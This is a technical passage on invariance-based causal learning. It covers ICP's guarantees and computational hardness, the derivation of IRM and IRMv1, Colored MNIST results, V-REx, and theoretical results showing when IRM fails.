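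The guarantee held in simulations. Peters and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets in each of 100 settings, and ICP wrongly identified a cause in no more than about 5% of datasets. Each of the six other procedures had an error rate of 40% or more in at least one setting. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of parents, performing best in 23 settings compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise.

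### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues also applied ICP to measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. They used two environments: 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and samples from 1,479 strains that each lacked a different gene. They took each gene in turn as the target and used ICP to look for other genes whose activity affected it.

The researchers also used the deletions to check the claimed effects. If gene A affects gene B, B's activity should change in the strain that lacks A. They counted a claimed effect as correct if B's activity in that strain fell in the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. To keep the check separate from the training data, they divided the strains into three groups, trained models on two groups at a time, and tested the models' claims about the genes deleted in the third. They also excluded any strain that lacked the target gene, because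 deleting the target changes the mechanism that determines its activity.

Testing every subset of 6,169 genes was impossible, so for each target the researchers used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidate genes, then tested only the 176 subsets containing up to three of them. They set the error rate at 1% for the whole study. If no subset fitted a target's data reasonably well, they made no claim about that target.

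The faster version of ICP found eight effects that the researchers could check, and six were correct. A random guess would be right 9.2% of the time, and eight random guesses would include more than four correct ones less than once in a thousand tries. Of the eight strongest effects according to each of four other methods, only one or two were correct.

This is good evidence that ICP can find real effects, but the numbers are small and depend on the settings. When the researchers relaxed the requirement that some subset fit well, 9 of 21 reported effects were correct. Two errors out of eight are also too many for a method with a 1% chance of making any error. Peters and colleagues suggest that hidden variables, nonlinear effects or side effects of the deletions may be responsible, or that the check may have wrongly counted a correct answer as an error. The check also counts indirect effects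 as correct, although ICP is meant to find direct causes. ICP reported eight of about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a target, while roughly 800,000 pairs met the criterion for an effect, some of them by chance.

### When the assumptions fail

Like the general argument for predicting from causes, the guarantee requires no hidden confounding and a fixed mechanism for $Y$, here across the training environments. It also requires that the relation is linear and that neither $Y$ nor its effects determine a data point's environment. A researcher could divide patients by home address, but not by whether they went to intensive care, because sicker patients are more likely to go. The researcher does not need to know which variables changed between environments, or how.

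If these conditions fail, ICP often names no causes. If nobody had recorded exposure in the toxin example, the only subsets left to test would be the empty set and the marker, and ICP would reject both using the two hospitals in the table. Peters and colleagues argue that this is typical, because a model that omits something important will usually fit differently in different environments. They also prove that, under some further assumptions, any variable ICP wrongly names is still an indirect cause of $Y$ rather than an effect of it.

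Nonlinear relations can cause worse errors. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, give an example in which the linear method names an effect as a cause. Suppose average exposure differs between hospitals, and

$$Y := X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y - X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + N_2$$

where the two noise terms are normally distributed with equal variance. Combining the equations gives

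$$Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + \tfrac12 (N_Y - N_2)$$

The last term is independent of both $X_1$ and $X_2$, so this linear rule is the best one at every hospital. A straight line through $X_1$ alone fits the curve differently at different levels of exposure. The linear method therefore rejects the true set of parents, $\{X_1\}$, and outputs $\{X_1, X_2\}$. The example depends on a precise balance between the two equations, so it is probably rare, but it shows that the guarantee does not hold when the assumed form of the relation is wrong.

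Nonlinear ICP replaces the linear hypothesis with a more general one, that knowing the environment provides no further information about $Y$ once the variables in $S$ are known. No useful test of this hypothesis keeps its error rate below $\alpha$ for every possible distribution, so Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared several tests that rely on extra assumptions. The most robust approach was to fit a flexible model to the pooled data and compare the distributions of its errors across environments. All the tests had difficulty finding the parents of $Y$ when there were more than two.

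Heinze-Deml and colleagues applied this version to national fertility rates, with continents as the environments and nine candidate causes. The method accepted three sets of variables. One contained only the death rate of children under five, while the other two contained infant mortality along with economic and social measures. No variable belonged to all three, so the output was empty. Yet every accepted set contained one of the two death rates, which nearly always rise and fall together. They therefore report *defining sets*, which are minimal groups of variables that include at least one member of every accepted set. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, each defining set contains a real cause. Here, at least one of the two death rates probably affects fertility, though we can't tell which from the data.

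The fertility study also tested transfer by leaving out one continent at a time and predicting how fertility in its countries had changed between 1973 and 2008. ICP's intervals, meant to contain the true change at least 80% of the time, did so 88% of the time, compared with 61% for a random forest, a standard prediction method, that used all nine variables. ICP's intervals are usually wider because they allow for uncertainty about which variables are causes.

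Hidden confounding requires testing a different hypothesis. In the earlier example where poverty raises both exposure and illness, $Y - X_1$ is no longer independent of exposure, but it still has the same distribution in every environment if poverty does. Peters and colleagues therefore drop the independence requirement and test only whether some coefficients give the errors the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression no longer finds those coefficients. Searching for them directly takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, unless the researcher makes stronger assumptions about how the environments differ.

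### The cost of searching

ICP requires a lot of computation even without hidden variables, because it tests subsets of the candidate variables. Thirteen candidates have 8,192 subsets, and forty have about a trillion. The search can stop early once the accepted sets have no variable in common, because the output will then be empty whatever else it accepts. If the output is not empty, the search must cover every subset. Users can reduce the number of tests by limiting the size of the subsets or by selecting promising candidates first, as in the yeast study, but they risk leaving out a parent.

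Gu and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general unless P = NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Gu and colleagues consider a simplified task with two environments, where the algorithm receives the exact variances and covariances of all the variables, so there is no sampling noise. The algorithm must determine whether some nonempty set of variables has the same nonzero least-squares coefficients in both environments. They show that this task is NP-hard, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

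The proof translates 3SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a search for invariant sets. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives. Each clause can be satisfied in seven ways, and the dataset has one variable for each way, so a formula with $k$ clauses becomes a dataset with $7k$ variables, plus one extra. Gu and colleagues choose the covariances in the second environment so that a set is invariant only if it contains the extra variable and exactly one variable for each clause, with no contradictions between them. Each invariant set then corresponds to one solution of the formula.

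The task remains hard even if there is at most one invariant set to find, so the difficulty doesn't come from choosing among many. Finding coefficients close to an invariant solution is also hard. These are worst-case results, however, and real datasets may be easier.

Gu and colleagues propose a relaxation that replaces the all-or-nothing choice of variables with a penalty. It minimizes

$$\text{average squared error} + \gamma \sum_{j} w_k(j)\,|\beta_j|$$

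To compute the weight $w_k(j)$, the method measures how much the best predictions from each set of at most $k$ variables that includes variable $j$ differ between environments, and takes the smallest value. A variable that belongs to some small invariant set therefore has no penalty. The user chooses $k$ to limit the computation and $\gamma$ to set how strongly unstable variables are penalized.

For the two hospitals in the table, $k = 1$ is enough. Exposure is invariant by itself and has no penalty, but the marker has one. If the hospitals contribute equal amounts of data, the rule at $\gamma = 0$ is ordinary regression, about $0.38\,X_1 + 0.62\,X_2$. As $\gamma$ rises, the weight on the marker shrinks until only $X_1$ remains. In general, a large enough $\gamma$ gives the causal rule if every parent belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ variables and if the environments differ enough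 to expose every misleading variable. Limiting the sets to $k$ variables makes the search faster but requires the first condition, which a user who doesn't know the parents can't easily check.

Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb keep the exact search but use an optimization program that can rule out large groups of subsets without testing each one. For each variable, their method finds the most nearly invariant set that excludes it. If even this set is clearly not invariant, the variable must be a parent. The program's running time still rises quickly with the number of variables.

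### Why the method doesn't work on pixels or text

ICP can only select from the variables it receives. In the pictures of cows and camels, the stable feature is the animal's shape, but the inputs are pixels, and a given pixel may show part of a cow in one picture and grass in the next. No fixed set of pixels contains the animal and excludes the background in every picture, so even if a computer could test every subset, it would not find one that corresponds to shape. Text has the same problem, because the tenth word of one document has no particular relation to the tenth word of another.

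Gu and colleagues also use cows and camels as an example, but they start with three features that have already been extracted: body shape, background color, and the temperature or time when the photograph was taken. ICP could work with a list like that. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) also starts with a list, in this case of named clinical variables. It uses a language model's answers about different patient populations to estimate the correlations between these variables, then tests which relations are invariant. For raw images and text, a method must learn the features as well as test them. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization to do both.

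## Invariant risk minimization: learning stable features from raw data

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training objective for a predictor with two parts. The *representation* $\Phi$ turns an input into features, and the *classifier* $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The goal is to learn a representation for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

### The objective

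Arjovsky and colleagues wrote this as a constrained minimization:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e$$

Here $w \circ \Phi$ means applying $\Phi$ and then $w$. The sum is the total training risk. The constraint requires that no other classifier on the same features has a lower risk in any of the environments. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimization.

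In the example of cows and camels, suppose the only feature is the background. An animal on grass is a cow 80% of the time in the first country and 90% in the second. The best classifier for such an animal outputs a probability of 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so no single classifier is optimal in both, and the background fails the constraint. If the only feature is shape, and the 18% error rate is the same for both animals, an animal that looks like a cow is a cow 82% of the time in both countries, so shape satisfies the constraint.

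The same reasoning works for any features under the two most common losses. With squared error, the best prediction for a feature value $h$ is the average of $Y$ among examples with that value. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the best prediction is the probability of the label, which is also the average of $Y$ if the labels are 0 and 1. One classifier is therefore optimal in two environments $e$ and $e'$ exactly when

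$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{e} \mid \Phi(X^{e}) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for every $h$ that occurs in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give a full proof. The condition that $h$ occurs in both environments matters. If every picture carried a logo that identified its country, a representation that included the logo would have no feature values in common between the countries, and it would satisfy the constraint trivially.

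This condition is weaker than ICP's because it covers only the average of $Y$ given the features, not the whole distribution of the prediction errors. If illness were less predictable at one hospital than at another, ICP would reject exposure as a predictor, but IRM would still accept it. However, IRM has no equivalent of ICP's limit on false discoveries.

Many representations can satisfy the constraint. For example, if cows are equally common in all the countries, a representation that maps every picture to the same value satisfies it. The total risk in the objective selects the most accurate of the permitted predictors. The constraint has no effect when the whole input already predicts the target in the same way everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues think this is often true when people label pictures by looking at them, and they expect ordinary training to do well in such cases.

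### From a constraint to a gradient penalty

Enforcing the constraint exactly would require finding the best classifier for every environment again whenever the representation changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a practical version, IRMv1, starting with linear classifiers and squared error.

They first replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \, D(w, \Phi, e) \right]$$

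The function $D$ measures how far $w$ is from being optimal in environment $e$, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much this counts.

If $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the environment's best classifier, an obvious choice, it can become very large near the right answer. At the first hospital in the ICP example, the best rule for predicting illness from exposure and the blood marker was $0.2\,X_1 + 0.8\,X_2$. Let the features be $X_1$ and $cX_2$, so that reducing $c$ to zero removes the marker, and let $w = (1, 0)$, which predicts from exposure alone. The best classifier on these features is $(0.2,\ 0.8/c)$, because a smaller feature needs a larger weight. The squared distance is then $0.64 + 0.64/c^2$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero.

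A better penalty uses the fact that a linear classifier is optimal under squared error when its errors are uncorrelated with every feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\left(w \cdot \Phi(X^e) - Y^e\right)\right] = 0$$

The squared length of the left-hand side measures how badly a classifier violates this condition. In the example, it is simply $c^2$.

| Scale of the marker, $c$ | Distance penalty | Correlation penalty |
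|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 64.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6,400.64 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When $c$ is exactly zero, the second weight has no effect and $w$ is optimal, so both penalties are zero. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which takes small steps that reduce the objective. These steps can reduce the correlation penalty to zero, but with the distance penalty they would lead away from the solution.

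The next step is to fix the classifier and train only the representation. This removes a redundancy, since doubling the features and halving the classifier's weights leaves every prediction unchanged. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear predictors, the classifier can even be the single number 1.0, in which case the representation outputs the prediction itself.

Finally, the left-hand side of the condition above is half the gradient of the squared-error risk with respect to $w$. The same gradient exists for other losses, which gives the general form of IRMv1:

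$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by slightly more or less than one would reduce the risk in environment $e$. If it would not, the penalty for that environment is zero. At $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM).

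In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues estimate the gradient from small batches of examples. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a result on average, so they multiply estimates from two separate batches instead.

IRMv1 is weaker than the original constraint because it only tests whether rescaling the predictions would help. For example, a classifier that always outputs zero passes this test. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to reject that classifier, but they left open whether the two terms together would rule out other unwanted predictors. Kamath and colleagues later found some that the two terms don't rule out, and *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) also gives examples.

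The penalty can also disappear when a network memorizes its training data, because it then has no risk to reduce in any environment, whatever features it uses. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* that this overfitting turns IRM into ERM and is the main reason for IRM's poor results on deep networks.

### The linear theorem

For a linear rule $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the toxin example, the two hospitals' penalties are both zero when

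$$a^2 + 2ab + 2.25\,b^2 = a + 2b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 4a^2 + 8ab + 6b^2 = 4a + 5b$$

Each equation describes an ellipse, and the ellipses meet at three points. These are the rule that always predicts zero, the exposure rule $X_1$, and $X_2 - 0.5\,X_1$. The last satisfies the equations only because the marker's noise variance happens to be a quarter of the exposure variance at both hospitals. IRM would still select the exposure rule, because its errors at the two hospitals add up to 2, compared with 2.5 for the last rule. Adding a hospital with a different ratio would rule out the last rule.

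Arjovsky and colleagues proved how many environments are enough in a linear model. They assume that

$$Y^e = \gamma \cdot Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e$$

where $Z_1$ contains the causes of the target and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of them. Other variables $Z_2$ may depend on the noise, as the blood marker does. The learner sees only inputs $X$ that are linear mixtures of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, but some linear transformation of $X$ must recover $Z_1$.

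Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the *rank* of the representation, which is the number of independent linear combinations of the inputs that it keeps. The theorem requires more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and they must differ enough from one another, a condition called *linear general position*. If so, a linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint in the training environments satisfies it in every environment the model allows.

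With ten inputs, a representation of rank 5 needs eight environments and one of rank 1 needs twenty. IRMv1 has a single output, which corresponds to rank 1, so it always needs $2d$ environments. In the toxin example, that means four hospitals.

For each environment, the proof uses a vector $q_e$ whose $d$ entries are the average products of each input with the prediction error. If the classifier is optimal, its errors are uncorrelated with every feature, so $\Phi q_e = 0$. A representation of rank $r$ sends only a space of $d - r$ dimensions to zero, so all the vectors $q_e$ must lie in that space. But linear general position means that, for every rule other than the causal one, these vectors span more than $d - r$ dimensions, so only the causal rule can satisfy the constraint.

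Unlike the results for ICP, the theorem doesn't require normally distributed data or particular kinds of intervention, and it allows the inputs to be mixtures of the causal variables. Linear general position also holds for almost every choice of the environments' covariance matrices. It fails if the environments are random splits of one dataset, because the splits have the same distribution. More generally, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, an unstable feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. If 80% of cows stood on grass in both training countries, the background would satisfy the constraint too.

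Arjovsky and colleagues had no such theorem for nonlinear models, the case for which they designed IRM. They tried and failed to formulate a nonlinear version of general position. Their experiments suggested that far fewer environments might often be enough. With 20 inputs, the linear theorem would require 40 environments at rank 1. In simulations with 20 inputs and only three environments, IRMv1 estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM or ICP did in all eight versions of the task, some of which had hidden confounders or mixed inputs.

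### Colored MNIST

To test IRMv1 on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built *Colored MNIST* from MNIST's handwritten digits. They labeled each image 0 if it showed a digit from 0 to 4 and 1 if it showed a digit from 5 to 9, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. A classifier that uses only the digit therefore has an expected accuracy of at most 75%.

Next, they colored each image red or green according to its final label, but switched the color for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A classifier that used only color would therefore be right 80% and 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

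The design depends on the label noise, which makes color a better predictor of the label than the digit in training. When digit and color point to different labels, the color is right 65% of the time in the pooled training data, so the most accurate rule always follows the color. Without the noise, the digit would determine the label exactly, and a network that could read digits would gain no accuracy from using color.

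The penalty in IRMv1 can detect that color is unstable. If the labels and colors are coded as $-1$ and $+1$, the multiple of the color that best predicts the label under squared error is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second. For the digit's class, the best multiple is 0.5 in both.

These were the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
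|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using only the digit | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM did much worse than chance on the test because it relied mainly on color. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher on the test, where it came within about six points of the grayscale model, which could not use color. The network received 392 numbers per image. For a linear model of rank 1 with that many inputs, the theorem would have required 784 environments, and IRMv1 was trained on two.

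This result made IRM well known, but it depended heavily on tuning. Kamath and colleagues report that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the model with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. They did not tune the ERM model in the same way. A developer could not choose settings this way for an unknown environment. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the search covered 50 trials and selected a penalty weight $\lambda$ of about 91,257, which took effect after 190 of roughly 500 training steps.

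*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) found that the original method worked on Colored MNIST only if the penalty increased at around step 200 to 300. Adding batch normalization, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, made the method work consistently, even without a sudden increase in the penalty.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 randomly chosen settings. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage did not come only from tuning on the test data. But the IRMv1 model they selected by the training objective did worse on the test data than a model that always predicts zero.

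Two of IRM's inventors later reported further problems. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) trained networks on Colored MNIST with nine methods designed for distribution shift, including IRMv1. All nine failed when they started from random weights, even though the researchers used the test data to choose the penalty weight and stopping time. IRMv1 reached only 54.0% accuracy. Training first with ERM raised this to 68.9%, but the result depended on how long that first stage lasted, and making it too long could lower some methods' accuracy by more than 20 points.

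The researchers also started networks from the correct solution, which they obtained by training on images without the color clue. Even with the largest penalty weight they had considered, further training with IRMv1 and five other methods made the networks rely more on color. Penalties that were too strong for reliable training from scratch were therefore still too weak to keep a good solution in place. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou raised IRMv1's accuracy to as much as 69.9% by first training a network to represent many different useful features.

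### Equal risks instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty. Their method, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks to the ordinary objective:

$$\min_{f} \; \sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\left(\{R^e(f)\}_e\right)$$

For the cow classifier, the background rule has risks of 0.20 and 0.10, which sum to 0.30 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape rule has a risk of 0.18 in both countries, so its risks sum to 0.36 and have zero variance. The shape rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective when $\beta$ exceeds 24.

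The method is based on the idea that future environments may differ in the same ways as the training environments, but by more. For example, the distribution in the third country, where only 10% of animals stand on their usual ground, equals eight times the first country's distribution minus seven times the second's. The risks combine in the same way, so in the third country the background rule has a risk of $8 \times 0.20 - 7 \times 0.10 = 0.90$ and the shape rule has a risk of 0.18. A rule whose risk is equal in all the training environments keeps that risk under any such extrapolation.

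*Group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), an older method, minimizes the largest training risk. This protects against mixtures of the training environments but not against extrapolation beyond them. On Colored MNIST, relying on color gives a lower worst-case training risk than relying on the digit, and group DRO reached only 22.3% test accuracy. V-REx reached 68.7%, slightly above IRMv1. Krueger and colleagues used the settings chosen for IRMv1 and changed only the penalty, so this result also depends on tuning on the test data.

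Equal risks and equal optimal classifiers are different requirements. The rule $X_2 - 0.5\,X_1$ satisfies IRM's constraint at the two hospitals, but its risk is 0.5 at one and 2 at the other, so V-REx would penalize it. The exposure rule is the only linear rule with equal risk at both hospitals.

V-REx does worse when the target is harder to predict in some environments than in others. Suppose the noise in illness has variance 1 at the first hospital and 1.25 at the second. The exposure rule is still the best way to predict illness from exposure at both, so its IRM penalty is zero, but its error is now larger at the second. With a very large $\beta$, V-REx would choose $0.75\,X_1 + 0.25\,X_2$, which relies partly on the marker to bring the two errors closer together. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, V-REx also performed poorly when the noise in the target varied between environments,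 while IRM succeeded.

Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades of color. V-REx did better than IRM on all three. When these differences were large, IRM did not beat chance with any of 340 random settings, while V-REx did with between 2% and 24% of them.

V-REx has theoretical limits similar to IRM's. Krueger and colleagues proved that, in a linear model, equal risks identify the causal rule if each input has three environments that set it to different values. The proof also assumes that the inputs include all the causes of the target and that the target's noise is constant. They offer no guarantee for deep networks with a limited number of environments.

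The two penalties also affect training differently as their weight increases. For a single feature with weight $b$, the IRMv1 penalty in environment $e$ is proportional to

$$b^2\left(q_e b - c_e\right)^2$$

where $q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X^2]$ and $c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY]$. It is zero when $b = 0$, but also when $b = c_e/q_e$, which is the weight that ordinary regression would choose in that environment. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, show that increasing the penalty can therefore change a network's reliance on an unstable feature unevenly, with sudden drops at high settings. V-REx reduces the reliance more gradually, though some of it remains at any finite $\beta$. Small neural networks followed both patterns in their experiments.

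Other variants change which quantity must match across environments or how training enforces the match. *Fishr* matches the variance of the gradients, and *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) recasts the problem as a game between environments. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, Lai and Wang (2024) replace the squared gradient in IRMv1 with the gradient's absolute value.

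## Proofs that invariant risk minimization can fail

IRM and V-REx both train predictors to behave consistently across the training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that a predictor can satisfy such criteria while relying on unstable features, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. Later papers found further failures, some in IRM itself and others only in IRMv1 or in large networks. Researchers have proposed fixes for several of these failures, but each requires its own assumptions.

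### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which a label $y$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, comes with stable features $z_c$ and unstable features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The mean and variance of the stable features are the same in every environment, while those of the unstable features depend on the environment $e$. The learner sees only a mixture of the two, though the mixture loses no information. The goal is the *optimal invariant predictor*, which makes the best use of all the stable features and ignores the unstable ones.

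For example, take one stable feature with mean 1 and two unstable features. All variances are 1, and both labels are equally common. The unstable features have mean $(2, 0)$ in one training environment and $(0, 2)$ in the other, so each of them is informative in only one environment. But consider their combination

$$\tilde z = \frac{z_{e,1} + z_{e,2}}{\sqrt 2}$$

For examples labeled $+1$, it has mean $\sqrt 2$ and variance 1 in both environments. Its relation to the label is therefore identical in both, and it satisfies IRM's constraint. Now suppose the unstable features have mean $(-2, -2)$ in a new environment:

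| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Stable feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $\tilde z$ | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Stable feature and $\tilde z$ | 95.8% | 4.2% |

IRM selects the most accurate predictor that satisfies its constraint, which is the one in the last row. Ordinary logistic regression on equal amounts of data from the two environments would give the same rule, so IRM has no advantage here. V-REx wouldn't help either, because this rule has the same risk in both training environments.

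In a third training environment with mean $(1, 3)$, the mean of $\tilde z$ is twice as large, so the best weight on it also doubles and $\tilde z$ is no longer invariant. No other linear combination of the unstable features has the same best weight in all three environments. A third mean of $(1, 1)$ would not have ruled out $\tilde z$, because $\tilde z$ would again have mean $\sqrt 2$.

In general, with $d_e$ unstable dimensions and equal variances, a combination of unstable features passes if the means of all $E$ environments have the same projection onto it. This imposes $E - 1$ equations and typically leaves $d_e + 1 - E$ independent directions that pass. With 100 unstable dimensions and ten environments, 91 such directions remain. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, apart from degenerate cases, the optimal invariant predictor is the optimum of linear IRM if and only if

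$$E > d_e$$

The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues gave a sufficient number of environments. This theorem gives a number that is both sufficient and necessary, and that number depends on how many unstable dimensions there are instead of how many inputs.

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in simulations with three stable and six unstable dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features and 99.8% using the unstable ones, as long as the unstable features' relation to the label held. With up to six environments, IRM usually matched ERM and failed when that relation reversed. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. Even then, the penalty weight and learning rate needed careful tuning to stop IRM from collapsing to the ERM solution.

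Using an unstable feature causes failure in some new environments but not in others. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyzes ordinary training with one stable and one unstable feature. In one setting, the stable feature matches the label 77.5% of the time and the unstable one 90% of the time in training, so the trained classifier follows the unstable feature. If that feature matches the label 85% of the time in a new environment, the classifier still does better than one that uses the stable feature. If it matches only 35% of the time, the classifier does worse than chance.

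### Predictors that look invariant only near the training data

With nonlinear representations, more environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved this by constructing a predictor that behaves differently in different regions of the feature space.

Suppose there are 1,000 unstable dimensions with variance 1. An example typically lies about 32 units from the mean of its class in its environment. A ball of radius 39 surrounds each such mean in the training environments. Inside the balls, the representation outputs only the stable features. Outside them, it also outputs the unstable features, which the classifier weights as ERM would.

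The theorem's bound implies that fewer than one training example in 30 trillion falls outside the balls. The predictor is identical to the optimal invariant predictor inside the balls, so its gradient penalty is almost zero. It uses more information outside them, which can lower its risk.

Suppose each coordinate of the environments' means comes from a standard normal distribution. The mean of a new environment will typically lie about 45 units from each training mean, and its examples about 55 units from the centers of the balls. Nearly all of these examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM solution. If the unstable features were useful in every training environment and their relation to the label reverses strongly enough in the new one, the predictor's error rate there is greater than 97.5% minus a small correction.

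This proves that the penalized objective allows such a predictor, but not that gradient descent would find it. An exact constraint would reject the predictor because its penalty isn't quite zero, though no realistic dataset could reveal that. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap. It could not work on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and color occurs in both training environments.

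Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that nonlinear IRM needs training environments that nearly cover the possible environments, and that ERM should then do just as well. The claim about ERM depends on what the training environments must cover. In Colored MNIST, they included every combination of digit and color but not the reversed proportions used in the test environment, and ERM still failed.

### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

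Kamath and colleagues found that predictors can pass IRMv1's rescaling test while violating IRM's full constraint, and that IRMv1 may then select one that transfers worse than ERM's predictor.

Their counterexample reduces Colored MNIST to two bits. $X_1$ stands for the digit's class and differs from the label $Y$ with probability 0.1. $X_2$ stands for the color and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment. All three variables are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss is half the squared error.

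Let a predictor $f$ output $a$ when both bits are $+1$ and $b$ when only $X_1$ is, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs. The IRMv1 penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$, which here means

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two values of $\beta$ satisfies it for all of them. There are four solutions. One is zero and one is $a = b = 0.8$, which ignores the color. The other two are $(0.956, 0.294)$ and the same numbers in reverse order, and both use the color. In the limit of a very large penalty, IRMv1 chooses $(0.956, 0.294)$ because it has the lowest training loss:

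| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss, $\beta = 0.25$ | Test loss, $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1's predictor passes the scaling test because its errors cancel. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best outputs would be 0.946 when digit and color agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The predictor's outputs are slightly too high in the first case and too low in the second, so multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't help. Full IRM requires each output to be optimal separately, which rules out this predictor.

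Adding training environments changes nothing as long as $\beta$ stays below 0.28 in all of them, and increasing the penalty weight makes IRMv1 rely more on the color. The problem arises when the label noise is below about 15%; the original Colored MNIST has 25%. All the nonzero predictors in the table have 90% accuracy in every environment because the sign of their output always follows the digit, so IRMv1's error is in how confident its predictions are. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ERM had similar test losses. IRMv1 therefore lost its advantage over ERM but did not do worse, although the theory predicted that it would.

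Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure to the term $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$. IRMv1 requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to equal this term in each environment, but the term itself can vary between environments, so nothing forces $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to stay the same. They propose comparing the environments directly. Their condition is that the average output for each label, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Y]$, must be the same everywhere. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires

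$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[f(X)\,Y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f(X)\,Y]$$

for every pair of training environments. In the two-bit example, $(0.9 - \beta)a + (\beta - 0.1)b$ is the same for two values of $\beta$ only if $a = b$, so the color drops out. For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya proved that MRI-v1 removes all unstable features if there are more environments than unstable dimensions and the environments differ enough. They don't need normally distributed features, but they need as many environments as Rosenfeld and colleagues do.

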